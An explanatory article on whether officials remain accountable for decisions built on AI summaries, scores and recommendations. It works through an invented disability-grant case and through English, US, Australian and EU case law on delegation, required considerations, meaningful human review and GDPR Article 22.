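# Human oversight of AI advice in government: whether officials remain accountable for decisions based on model outputs

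## What AI advice to officials is, and what oversight and accountability mean

AI advice to officials is any summary, classification, score, draft or recommendation that a model produces and an official uses to make or prepare a decision. Some of these models score new cases using patterns in old ones. Others are language models, which generate text using patterns learned from very large amounts of writing. The decision may concern a benefit claim, a visa or a policy. Each decision has a decision-maker, meaning the person or body to whom the law gives the power to decide, or someone to whom that person or body has validly delegated it.

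Officials have always worked from summaries that other people prepared, and ministers seldom read a whole file. Language models make these summaries quick and cheap to produce, so software can now do preparatory work that junior colleagues used to do. A person still signs the letter, but it is hard to know how much of the decision that person made.

### One grant file, three forms of advice

In an invented case, Ms Moran, who has multiple sclerosis, applies for a disability grant for people who cannot manage stairs safely on most days. Her sixty-page file contains the form, letters from two doctors, an occupational therapist's report of a home visit, and her own account of an ordinary week. On page 41, the therapist writes that Ms Moran climbed the stairs without help during the visit, but that on four or five days a week she cannot. A language model condenses the file to one page. The summary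 gives her diagnosis and medication and states that she climbed the stairs unaided, but omits that on most days she cannot. A caseworker reads the summary and drafts a recommendation to refuse the grant. The senior official who has the power to decide reads the draft and the summary, then signs the recommendation.

Nothing in the summary is false.

The office could instead have fully automated the decision. A program would have applied the grant rules to the data on the form and sent the refusal, and no person would have opened the file unless Ms Moran complained.

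Alternatively, a model could produce a recommendation, such as "refuse" or a score of 31 out of 100, which the caseworker accepts or rejects. Durham Constabulary, an English police force, used such a tool from 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, reports in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that they frequently followed the rating. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions influenced by a system's recommendations.

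Ms Moran's office uses neither. Its model writes a summary, which shapes what the caseworker sees. A real example is the tool the British Home Office introduced in April 2026 to condense asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims, according to *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026).

Some systems fall between these forms. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that helps choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, staff should review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports the department's assurance that a member of staff will always decide the selected cases. Even if staff do, the model still influences which claimants face a review. The article also cites research by the Administrative Fairness Lab, a critic of the reviews, which found payment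 errors in only 21 per cent of them.

### Why the summary is the hardest to oversee

When a model recommends a refusal, the caseworker at least knows that she has a proposal to weigh against the evidence. Ms Moran's summary contains no recommendation for her to weigh. To discover that it omits half a sentence from the therapist's report, the caseworker would have to read the report itself, and if she read every report in full she would hardly need the summary.

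No one in the office then notices the omission. The caseworker reasons honestly from the summary and writes the recommendation to refuse herself. The senior official checks her recommendation against the summary and finds that they agree, because she based one on the other. Two people have now reviewed the case without seeing page 41. Managers can count how often staff reject a model's recommendations, but to count the facts missing from its summaries they would have to go back to the files.

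Similarly, the EDPS says that what users receive from decision-support systems in general often reflects a series of analytical steps and choices the system has already made. It was referring to predictions and recommended decisions, but this seems even more true of summaries, because summarizing is mostly choosing what to leave out.

A summary does leave the official to weigh the evidence, whereas a score of 31 does part of the weighing for her. A tired colleague condensing sixty pages by hand might also have dropped the same half-sentence, and a good model may make fewer such omissions. But greater accuracy wouldn't remove the difference in oversight. The senior official can ask a colleague why she left out the therapist's qualification, and the colleague has to justify herself. A model will generate an answer to the same question, but no one can hold it accountable for a bad one.

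Suppliers sometimes present it as a merit that users barely notice such tools. *The Best Public Sector AI May Be the AI People Barely Notice*, a guest article published by the British technology trade body techUK, describes models that draft a first interpretation of the evidence in care assessments, which a reviewer can accept, challenge or change. The article also says users should be able to see how AI-generated outputs enter their work. That is sensible but hard to square with the title, because a reviewer who barely notices the AI has little reason to check what it left out.

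### What accountability means

Departments often use "accountable" to mean little more than conscientious. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, calls this accountability as a virtue. His *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, an institutional arrangement in which a forum can hold an actor to account. The second concept is more useful to anyone who has to inspect an office, because they can check whether each part of the arrangement exists.

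*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences. The forum may be a superior, a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist.

Suppose Ms Moran appeals to a tribunal. The senior official is the actor and the tribunal is the forum. The official must tell the tribunal what she decided and on what grounds, and its members can ask what she made of the therapist's report. They then judge whether the refusal was sound. If it was not, they may cancel it or make criticisms that reach her superiors.

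Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, and some consider reporting, justification and debate enough. Bovens includes them because the possibility of consequences, even if none follow, distinguishes giving an account from a non-committal supply of information. He avoids the word "sanction" because ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress without being able to punish anyone formally, and because forums sometimes approve of what they find. He also considers transparency insufficient for accountability. If the grant office published a notice that it summarises files with a language model, that would help a tribunal ask better questions, but it would not oblige any particular official to explain why Ms Moran was refused.

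Most offices contain several accountability relationships. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on algorithmic decision support, treats responsibility as shared among several actors, who are accountable both within the organisation and to outside forums. The caseworker answers to the senior official, and whoever chose the summarising tool answers to the head of the department.

Accountability is easy to confuse with three neighbouring ideas, which the grant file helps to separate.

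| Idea | What it asks | In the grant file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accountability | Who must explain the decision to a forum that can judge it? | The senior official, before the tribunal |
| Causal responsibility | What brought the refusal about? | The missing half-sentence, the caseworker's draft, the signature, and the choice of a one-page limit |
| Legal liability | Who must pay or put things right under the law? | Perhaps the department, with no personal debt for the official |
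| Blame | Who acted badly? | Possibly nobody, or a manager who allowed four minutes a file |

Accountability overlaps with causation, liability and blame. A forum's work includes establishing causes. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a book chapter, quotes the scholar Olsen, who lists "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility" among the elements of accountability. Bovens lists civil remedies and criminal penalties among the possible consequences, so liability can result from an account. A forum may also assign blame. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) discusses answerability for blameworthy action alongside Bovens's relational definition. Blame and accountability can each occur without the other. The senior official may give a full account and not be blamed by the tribunal, or a newspaper may blame the caseworker without asking her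 to explain.

### The person in the loop

Having a human in the loop means that a person must act before a model's output takes effect. Ms Moran's file goes through two such people. FedScoop's opinion article *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* observes that someone can satisfy this requirement while lacking the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the system. Meaningful review is a stricter standard. It requires a person who has the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome, and who uses them.

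All of those conditions matter. When the English exams regulator Ofqual standardised grades by algorithm in 2020, it had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The EDPS defines meaningful oversight slightly differently, as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. That is a sound aim for a whole programme but hard to apply to a single case, where a careful reviewer may only confirm a correct result.

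Automation bias means following a machine's output, or failing to look further because of it, when other available information shows that the output is wrong. A caseworker shows this bias if she accepts the machine's recommendation to refuse even though the therapist's report contradicts it, or if the summary looks so complete that she never opens the report. Experimenters have found the bias even in experienced professionals.

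Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which a person rejects a machine's output when following it would give a better result. After catching one bad summary, the caseworker might ignore the next one and miss its correct warning that a medical certificate has expired.

Selective adherence means following a machine's output mainly when it agrees with what one already believed. A caseworker who suspects that people with fluctuating conditions exaggerate might accept every low score without checking it and send the high ones back for more evidence. Her record would show many disagreements with the model, which a manager could easily mistake for independent judgment.

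### Two questions to put to any decision

Does someone answer for the decision? And did that person exercise judgment? An office can satisfy one of these and fail the other.

If the senior official signs eighty files in a morning, including Ms Moran's, and only glances at each, she still answers for the refusal. Her name is on the letter, the tribunal can summon her, and her career may suffer if the refusal turns out to be indefensible. But she answers for a judgment she never made, because she has formed no view of whether Ms Moran can climb her stairs on most days.

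In a second version of the case, the senior official distrusts the summary, reads all sixty pages, finds the therapist's full sentence and weighs it against the doctors' letters. She still refuses the grant, for reasons a fair-minded colleague would respect. But her refusal letter gives no name or reasons, refusals of this grant cannot be appealed, and her superiors never look at individual refusals, so nobody can require her to explain the decision, even though she made it with care.

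An official who expects to answer for a decision has good reason to think about it, and sometimes she does. But that incentive depends on a forum that asks how she reached her view and can tell a considered refusal from a rubber stamp, which is difficult when a plausible summary sits on top of a file she may not have read. Good judgment by officials doesn't remove the need for accountability, because Ms Moran cannot know whether the official who handled her case was careful. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) grounds accountability partly in democratic theory, as something public bodies owe to citizens whether or not it improves decisions. Some scholars fear an accountability gap, in which no person can properly answer for a harmful decision.

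### What officials use, and what departments tell them

Officials already commonly use AI at work. In May 2026 the Association of Higher Civil and Public Servants, an Irish union, published a survey answered by almost half of its 4,500 members. Almost half of respondents said they used AI at work at least weekly, and just over a quarter said they used it daily, according to The Irish Times' *Use of artificial intelligence among senior civil servants 'increasingly common'* (2026). Of the senior staff who used it, 68 per cent felt inadequately trained, and 49 per cent of respondents said their workplace lacked sufficiently clear guidelines. Keen users may have been more likely to respond, so the figures for use could be too high.

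Much of this work is preparatory. Northern Ireland's agriculture and environment minister told the assembly member Patsy McGlone that his department uses AI to summarise reports and support the first analysis of consultation data, though not to draft policy or legislation directly (McGlone, 2026, *AQW 44969/22-27*). The First Minister's department said its staff use AI to draft and refine briefing materials (McGlone, 2026, *AQW 44967/22-27*). Australia's government intends every public servant to have access to generative AI tools, according to *The Vision*, a page of its AI plan for the public service.

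Departmental rules tend to concentrate on finished documents. In April 2026 Irish ministers answered a series of parliamentary questions from the Labour politician Ged Nash, and The Irish Times collected the replies:

- Finance tells staff not to generate official content with AI, including memos for Government, ministerial speeches and answers to parliamentary questions. They may use it only as an aid.
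- Transport also forbids AI in drafting answers to parliamentary questions, but allows first drafts of some other official documents.
- Health bars generative AI from official work by default, unless there is an approved business case after a risk assessment.
- Children requires human oversight of any drafting, and disclosure of AI-generated content.
- Agriculture does not permit AI for policy documents, speeches or other official documents.
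- Enterprise allows AI for research, initial drafts and "supporting decision making". Staff must make their own value judgments and remain "100 per cent responsible for all outputs".

A minister told the Oireachtas (2025), the Irish parliament, that the National Cyber Security Centre had advised public bodies as early as June 2023 against using generative AI to answer parliamentary questions or help draft policy. The *Guidelines for the Responsible Use of AI in the Public Service* (gov.ie, May 2025) are broader and aim at "firmly placing the human in the process".

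Little of this would have helped Ms Moran. A ban on AI-written documents would cover the refusal letter, which her caseworker wrote herself, but would not cover the summary that led to it. In Ireland, the Department of Further and Higher Education already used AI for summarising, and the departments of Education and Social Protection were running trials. Social Protection said its trial was small and limited to general knowledge tasks, and that officers review, verify and validate every output before use. None of the replies printed in The Irish Times explains what officers check a summary against.

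The use of AI in casework can also go unnoticed when officials are asked only about speeches and parliamentary answers. The Irish justice minister replied that his department used AI for neither. In September, McNally (2026), in *Department of Justice criticised for using AI to manage immigration status*, reported a warning from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that shortcomings in a system the department used for immigration applicants could harm vulnerable people. This is compatible with the minister's reply, which did not address casework.

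IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* describes a more relevant rule at Australia's Department of Finance. Staff must disclose AI content that significantly influences decisions on policy, advice or operations, but need not disclose routine summarising that a staff member reviews and approves. Ms Moran's summary fits both descriptions, though her caseworker would probably have considered it routine.

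The Irish enterprise department describes staff as "100 per cent responsible" for what AI produces, but it does not specify the forum they answer to or which member of staff is responsible. In Ms Moran's office, that could be the caseworker who wrote the recommendation or the senior official who signed it. Only the senior official has the power to refuse the grant.

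## Establishing who decides in law and what that person must consider

The invented story assumes that only the senior official can refuse Ms Moran's grant, but in a real office someone has to establish from the law who has the power to decide. Courts worked out how to do this long before language models existed, because ministers and senior officials have always signed decisions based on files that other people read for them.

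Court judgments suggest four steps. The first is to identify the person or body to whom the statute gives the power, and the second is to check whether they validly delegated it. The third is to list what the law requires the decision-maker to consider. The fourth is to establish what information the decision-maker actually had and whether they had a real chance to use it. The cases below come from England, the United States and Australia. They do not bind courts in other countries, but the judges were dealing with much the same problem.

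### Finding the holder of the power

The statute is the place to start when identifying who decides in law, because an organisation chart only shows who does the work. Some statutes name a minister or an office such as a commissioner, while others allow any authorised officer to decide.

In England, officials can usually exercise powers that a statute gives to a minister. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the owners of a food factory objected that an official had taken the wartime decision to requisition it. The Court of Appeal rejected the objection, and Lord Greene reasoned that no minister could personally attend to everything that statutes assign to ministers. Responsible officials therefore act for them, and constitutionally the official's decision is the minister's own. Parliament can hold the minister to account for it, including for having chosen someone too junior.

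Other powers belong to one person alone. Australia's Migration Act allows the immigration minister to cancel a visa in the national interest without first hearing from the holder, but only if the minister makes the decision personally. In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the Federal Court of Australia took this requirement as a sign that Parliament wanted the power used at the highest level of government.

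Where officials can exercise a minister's power on the minister's behalf, as in *Carltona*, the official who reads an AI summary of a case may be the decision-maker. Where the minister must exercise the power personally, that official is an adviser, and the minister still has to consider the case.

### Checking the delegation

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936) concerned the fees that market agencies could charge for buying and selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum fees, which the statute allowed only after a "full hearing". An examiner took the testimony and an Acting Secretary listened to the oral argument. The Secretary then signed the order, stating in it that he had carefully considered the entire record. The agencies alleged that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence, had not considered their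 briefs, and knew about the case only from talking to his staff.

The government pointed out that the Acting Secretary was an Assistant Secretary who could lawfully take on such duties. Chief Justice Hughes answered that this would have raised a question of delegation if the same man had gone on to make the order. But he heard the argument and took no responsibility for the decision. The Secretary took that responsibility, though the agencies said he had heard nothing. Hughes also rejected the idea that the power belonged to the department as a whole, so that one official could examine the evidence and another could make the findings.

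Officials can also be wrong about their own authority. The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) involved a power to cancel interest on unpaid tax. The statute gave the power to the Commissioner of Taxation, who had delegated it to a Deputy Commissioner. An officer, Mr Celantano, could use it in the Deputy Commissioner's name. He believed a more senior officer had to approve any amount above A$75,000, but in law he could have cancelled all the interest himself. Anyone checking who may use a power should therefore read the written authorisation as well as ask staff what they think they may do.

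A statute can allow an office to delegate a decision to software. In his dissent in that case, Justice Kerr cited section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, which treats a computer program's decision as the agency's own, and called such provisions still uncommon. Without such a provision, an ordinary power to delegate to officers would be a weak basis for letting a model decide, because a model is not an officer. Most offices that use AI summaries would say that they delegate nothing and that the model only assists. Whether that is true depends on what the decision-maker does with the summary.

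### Listing what the law obliges her to consider

Hughes summed up the duty in *Morgan* as "The one who decides must hear." By hearing he meant considering evidence and argument, which could be in writing. He expressly allowed an examiner to take evidence and "competent subordinates" to sift and analyse it, provided that the person who made the decision then appraised the evidence that justified it. The U.S. Supreme Court confined this duty to proceedings that resemble a judge's work, as distinct from ordinary executive action. A decision on a disability claim after a hearing probably resembles a judge's work more than a minister's choice of policy does.

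Australian and English courts have said more about briefs. In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), a minister had relied on a departmental brief to approve a grant of Aboriginal land. The brief left out a mining company's information about the location of its mineral deposit, and so about how badly the grant would harm the company. The company won in the High Court of Australia. Chief Justice Gibbs accepted that the minister did not have to read all the papers and could rely on a summary. But he added, in a passage the Federal Court of Australia quoted in *Carrascalao*, that the summary had to bring to the minister's attention every material fact he was legally bound to consider, unless the fact was insignificant.

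The English Court of Appeal addressed the same problem in *National Association of Health Stores* (2005), a challenge to a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava. The claimants complained that officials had left information about a dissenting expert out of the minister's brief. The judges refused to treat the minister as knowing what officials knew. They still upheld the ban, because the law did not require the minister to consider the missing information.

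A brief may lawfully omit a great deal, including facts that a careful colleague would have included. An omission makes the decision unlawful when it concerns something the decision-maker had to consider. The list of required considerations should therefore come before the summary. It begins with the factors the statute names, then adds those that the statute's wording or purpose makes mandatory. Some statutes name almost none. The visa power in *Carrascalao* had no express list, but the minister accepted that he had to consider the merits of each man's case. The list should also identify what the decision-maker must ignore. Hughes required the Secretary to ignore circumstances that should not legally influence him, and an AI summary can introduce such a circumstance as easily as it can omit a relevant one.

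Judges have disagreed about whether a summary is enough when a statute requires a minister to consider particular documents. *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), an Australian case, concerned a report on an Aboriginal site and the representations attached to it. According to extracts in the Federal Court of Australia's *Carrascalao* judgment, Justice Burchett thought that others could help the minister find out what the documents contained, but that he had to evaluate them himself. Justice Kiefel thought a mere summary was insufficient because the minister would then be considering someone else's view of the representations. The High Court considered the issue in *McQueen* (2024), where a minister had personally refused to reverse a visa cancellation, a decision that officials also have the power to make. It held that the minister did not have to read the representations himself if the department's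 account put them properly before him.

The judges in *Carrascalao* had already accepted accurate and sufficiently comprehensive summaries, with some limits that apply readily to AI. A materially deficient summary may lead a court to infer that the minister did not properly carry out the decision-making process. If the brief includes an instruction to consider the attached documents, the minister cannot treat the brief as a substitute for them. Summarising an argument is also riskier than summarising a fact, because an argument can lose its force when shortened. For example, Ms Moran's account of an ordinary week is partly an argument about why one good day on the stairs proves little, and a model could reproduce every fact in the account but leave out that argument.

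### Finding out what she had, and for how long

*Carrascalao* is unusually useful because the evidence shows almost minute by minute what the minister received. The case concerned Mr Carrascalao and Mr Taulahi, who had criminal records and past links to motorcycle gangs. At 4:15 pm on 14 December 2016 the court set aside the minister's earlier cancellations of their visas and ordered their immediate release from immigration detention. The department had expected to lose and had begun preparing new submissions before the judgment.

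| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 6:12 pm | Mr Taulahi's lawyers email representations to the minister's general mailbox, which staff monitor only until 5 pm |
| 7:37 pm | The department emails about 370 pages on Mr Carrascalao to the minister's office |
| 7:43 pm | It emails about 330 pages on Mr Taulahi |
| 7:49 pm | A member of the minister's staff texts: "I should have it sorted in 40 min" |
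| 8:08 pm | The department sends a corrected version of the Carrascalao papers |
| 8:18 pm | The minister cancels Mr Taulahi's visa |
| 8:25 pm | The minister cancels Mr Carrascalao's visa |

The minister decided one case 35 minutes after the department emailed the papers and the other after 48 minutes. The two periods overlap and include any time that staff spent printing. To read all the papers, he would have had to get through almost 15 pages a minute, even if he had read without pause from 7:37 pm. He never saw the representations from Mr Taulahi's lawyers, which staff found the next morning.

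He completed the paperwork by circling an option on each form, signing a statement that he had considered all the information before him, and signing the department's draft reasons unchanged. But the Federal Court of Australia asked whether he had engaged in an "active intellectual process" on the merits, a phrase from *Tickner*. It concluded that he "did not have sufficient time" to do so, as quoted by Migration Alliance (2017), an Australian trade site. The judges set aside both decisions and ordered the men's release.

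The judges did not fix a minimum reading speed. They said that a court should not lightly make such a finding, that the men had to prove it with clear evidence, and that the outcome depended on the circumstances. The minister had decided both cases earlier that year and might have remembered something about them, but he gave no evidence. In a 2020 case, the Federal Court of Australia dismissed a Mr Chetcuti's challenge to a cancellation on which the minister had spent about an hour. Donnelly (2018), an Australian legal scholar, agrees that the minister in *Carrascalao* failed to consider the cases as a whole, but finds it paradoxical that the court also went to some lengths to show that the minister had actively thought about his justification.

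The reasoning also applies to committees. *Carrascalao* recounts an older case in which a council approved a development after late changes to the conditions. The approval failed because some members had no reasonable opportunity to understand what the changes meant. A council that receives an AI briefing minutes before a vote could face the same objection.

If an official may lawfully rely on a one-page summary, ten minutes could be enough time to consider it, and the legal question becomes whether the summary was good enough. A short reading time is strongest as evidence that she did not properly consider the material when the summary was thin, the brief told her to read the attachments, or she signed a statement that she had read everything.

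### How far a court will look into an official's mind

Ms Moran cannot simply demand to know what the senior official was thinking. In 1936 the government told the U.S. Supreme Court that administration might be paralysed if people could make officials testify about how carefully they had deliberated. It argued that it was enough to presume that officials are conscientious and do their duty, which lawyers call the presumption of regularity. Hughes nevertheless held that the Secretary's own account of his procedure was not conclusive, because otherwise a mere assertion would defeat the statute. He sent the case back so that the agencies could try to prove their allegations.

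The dispute came before the U.S. Supreme Court three more times, the last in *United States v. Morgan* (1941). By then, the agencies had questioned the Secretary at trial about how he studied the record and consulted his subordinates. His answers reflected well on him, showing that he had handled the enormous record much as judges do and had conferred with the examiner. Justice Frankfurter nevertheless wrote that the Secretary should never have been questioned, because a judge may not be questioned that way and the administrative process deserves equal respect. Frankfurter assumed that cabinet officers with such duties are people of conscience and intellectual discipline.

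The first of these two rulings allows a citizen to prove that the official never considered the evidence, but the second takes away the most direct way of proving it. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court later allowed officials' testimony in some circumstances, such as a strong showing of bad faith. Otherwise a challenger has to rely on documents and the timing of events.

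That is how the men won in *Carrascalao*, although the Australian judges were more willing to draw conclusions when a minister gave no evidence. Four departmental officers gave written evidence, some of which existed only because the Chief Justice had ordered an explanation for the delay in releasing the men. The judgment describes an earlier Australian case in which a minister relied on his adviser's evidence that the minister normally read everything. The representations would have taken some days to read, and the minister had a few days at most. He never gave evidence, and the court found that he had not considered the representations.

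The presumption concerns the official's conduct, so it is no reason to think that a model's summary is complete. An official who honestly did her duty but relied on a defective summary may still have missed something she was required to consider.

### When nobody reached a conclusion

In *Pintarich*, a computer-generated letter announced a result that no official had chosen. Mr Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, of which roughly A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. After speaking to both men, Mr Celantano, the tax officer, understood that Mr Pintarich would pay the tax itself while the office considered the request. Mr Celantano entered some details into a template for bulk letters. The system produced and sent a letter, which he did not read, accepting a lump sum of A$839,115.43 that was "inclusive of" estimated interest. According to Accountants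 Daily, an Australian trade publication, he could not change the text or the interest calculation in the system.

Mr Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him that it had sent the letter in error, and in 2016 it cancelled only a small part of the interest. He argued that the tax office had already made its decision in the letter and could not make another.

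All three judges of the Federal Court of Australia agreed that the letter, read naturally, offered to settle the whole debt, but two of them ruled against the taxpayer. As AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) summarises their test, a valid decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation of that conclusion. Mr Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, so there had been no decision. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair and might make official letters less reliable, but thought the facts were "quite unusual" and unlikely to recur often. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 because it thought the appeal had insufficient prospects of success, as The Tax Institute (2018) reported in a critical blog post.

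Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Mr Celantano had the authority, was doing the job he was paid to do, and meant to send a letter. Justice Kerr thought the legal position would have been the same if Mr Celantano had dictated a letter, received a mistyped version and signed it without checking. He warned that agencies could otherwise disown a decision by pointing to a difference between what an officer thought and what the letter conveyed. He also observed that automated systems were already making decisions in bulk, and that the expectation of a human mental process "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past".

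His doubt about the majority's forecast looks well founded. Officials who only glance at AI drafts before sending them will sometimes send things they did not mean, and a language model can vary its wording in ways that a fixed template cannot. On the majority's reasoning, an agency could then avoid being bound by an accidentally generous letter by proving that nobody had reached the conclusion in it.

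The same test could help someone whose claim a system has refused. If no official reached a conclusion about her claim, she could argue that it is still undecided and ask a court to order a decision. But where a statute allows appeals only against a "decision", the agency might reply that she has nothing to appeal against. Courts may be able to avoid that result, because the majority accepted that their description of a decision may not fit every legal issue.

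### Whether the rules carry over from an assistant to a model

In almost all of these cases, someone had read at least part of the file. A colleague who summarises a file has to justify what she leaves out because she holds an office, owes duties to her employer and may face discipline if she misleads the person who signs. *Carltona* depends on this arrangement, since officials answer to the minister, who answers to Parliament for them. If a model condenses the file and nobody reads the original, the decision-maker is worse off than the Secretary in *Morgan*, who could at least talk to the examiner.

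A minister's duty is the same whoever wrote the brief. Gibbs asked whether the summary brought the material facts to the minister's attention, and the author's rank and good faith did not make up for a missing fact. A court can apply the same test to an AI summary by comparing it with the file.

This reply seems right about what the official must consider, and it means that offices can judge an AI summary without a new legal doctrine. It is less convincing about how she can know that the summary is adequate. Hughes allowed *competent* subordinates to sift evidence, and an office judges a clerk's competence from training, supervision and past work. To judge a model's competence, it would need test results on files like these. When the case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in 1938, counsel for the market agencies went further, arguing that sifting may not be one-sided and that subordinates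 must present competing inferences fairly. This was counsel's argument, not the Court's ruling, but it describes well what Ms Moran's summary failed to do.

In *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), Judge Christopher McNall of the British First-tier Tribunal showed how a decision-maker might carefully account for using AI. He disclosed that he had used an AI tool to summarise the papers in a dispute about the disclosure of documents, a narrow procedural matter that he decided without an oral hearing. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and stated that he had weighed the arguments himself. The parties could see from his disclosure what to challenge if they disagreed, which they could not have done from a standard statement that he had considered the papers.

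Law reform has been slower than governments' adoption of automation and AI. Australia's Administrative Review Council reported on automated assistance in government decisions as early as 2004, as Justice Kerr noted, yet the court in *Pintarich* still had to work out from older cases what counted as a decision. The Law Commission of England and Wales's July 2025 discussion paper on AI and the law was meant to prompt debate and proposed no specific reforms. For now, officials are guided by the older cases and any separate statutory duty of human review that applies to them.

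### Ms Moran's refusal under each line of authority

Suppose the grant statute requires the decision-maker to consider how much the applicant's mobility varies from day to day, but nobody in the office handling Ms Moran's application had this requirement in mind. The AI summary mentions only that she climbed the stairs unaided. The senior official signs the refusal, and Ms Moran's lawyer asks a court to set it aside.

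*Peko-Wallsend* gives the lawyer her best argument. The statute required the official to consider variation, page 41 contained the material fact, and the summary did not bring it to the official's attention. The fact is significant because it decides whether Ms Moran qualifies. The lawyer does not have to show that anyone was careless or explain why the model left the fact out.

Under *National Association of Health Stores*, the department cannot defend the decision by saying that page 41 was in its files, or that its software had processed the page, because the official herself did not know what it said. Ms Moran might still lose under the same case if the statute did not mention variation. Her lawyer would then have to show that the statute implicitly required the official to consider it. She would have a good argument, since no one can decide from evidence about one day whether a person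 is unable to manage stairs on most days. Omitting something merely helpful, such as the therapist's years of experience, would probably not make the decision unlawful.

*Carltona* would settle only whether the right person signed. If the statute named the minister, the official could normally decide in the minister's place but would still have to consider what the minister had to consider.

In an American case with a right to a hearing, the 1936 ruling in *Morgan* would allow the official to use sifted evidence, but she would have to appraise the evidence that mattered before deciding. The 1941 ruling would probably prevent the lawyer from questioning the official about how she read the file. The lawyer would need the summary to compare it with page 41, and she can do that only if the office kept it.

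Under *Carrascalao*, the time an official spent can also be evidence of whether she considered the file. If she signed eighty files in a four-hour morning, she had an average of three minutes for each. A court could infer from this that she did not look beyond the summary, and a printed declaration that she had considered the whole file would do little to rebut that inference. Three minutes might have been defensible if the summary had been complete and accurate.

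*Pintarich* matters least here, because the official reached a conclusion and the refusal letter expressed it. If the caseworker had entered some data and the system had sent out a refusal that nobody had chosen, Ms Moran's application would still be undecided on the majority's test.

The applicant may not get the grant even if she wins in court. A court that sets aside a decision of this kind usually sends it back to the official, who may refuse again after considering page 41 if she has lawful reasons. In *Carrascalao*, the minister cancelled both visas again about four hours after the court set aside his first cancellations.

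## Judging whether the law would count the review as meaningful

A court that reviews Ms Moran's refusal will ask what the official considered. Under newer laws on personal data and AI, an office's obligations depend on how much a person contributed to a decision that software helped to produce. The office may have to stop using the system, offer claimants extra safeguards, or change nothing.

One case makes these laws easier to compare. In another grant office, a model reads each claim and recommends granting or refusing it. An officer sees the recommendation, a score and a link to the file, and may reject any recommendation without asking anyone. He approves one recommendation a minute, or 420 in a seven-hour day.

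### The European ban and the token reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them and protects the person's rights. A grant office will usually have to rely on the last of these exceptions.

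European regulators have rejected a literal reading of "solely" in Article 22, which would let an office avoid the article by having someone click a button. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), from the Dutch data protection regulator, quotes their joint guidelines on the GDPR, under which an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". Oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

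The Dutch regulator's March 2025 consultation draft sets no ideal review time, because the time needed depends on the context, and says that decisions with milder consequences may need less. But the regulator considers a review less meaningful the less time the assessor has. The officer who handles 60 cases an hour has one minute for each. In that time he could check whether a medical certificate has expired, but he could not read an occupational therapist's report and compare it with two doctors' letters.

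The officer must also be free to use facts that the algorithm did not process. The regulator warns that the decision could still count as solely automated if he is not. He must be able to use his authority in practice, too. In Poland, employment advisers could correct an algorithm's profile of a jobseeker, but a trainer warned them that the ministry would check their corrections and that they would have to justify them. They rarely corrected anything. The draft also cites an Austrian ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers not to adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

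The regulator published its final guidance on 23 July 2025. The guidance kept the requirements of manageable workloads and real authority to override, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The EDPS has suggested a stricter working rule, under which an organisation presumes that a system is deciding by itself if people rely heavily on its recommendations. The EDPS offers this as practical advice and says it is not interpreting the law.

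### When the score is the decision

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered a different way around Article 22 in a case about credit scores. SCHUFA, a German company, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked how her score was calculated, SCHUFA described its method broadly but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the lending decisions.

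In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court read "decision" broadly and relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. A score with such a "determining role" already affected the applicant significantly. The CJEU also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

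SCHUFA argued that it only prepared a decision for someone else to make. The judges thought that accepting this would leave a gap in the law. SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a German forum for legal scholars, it is not obvious that a score is a decision, and the result depended heavily on the German court's description of lenders' usual practice. The CJEU did not investigate that practice itself. As MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains, it left the German court to establish whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's case.

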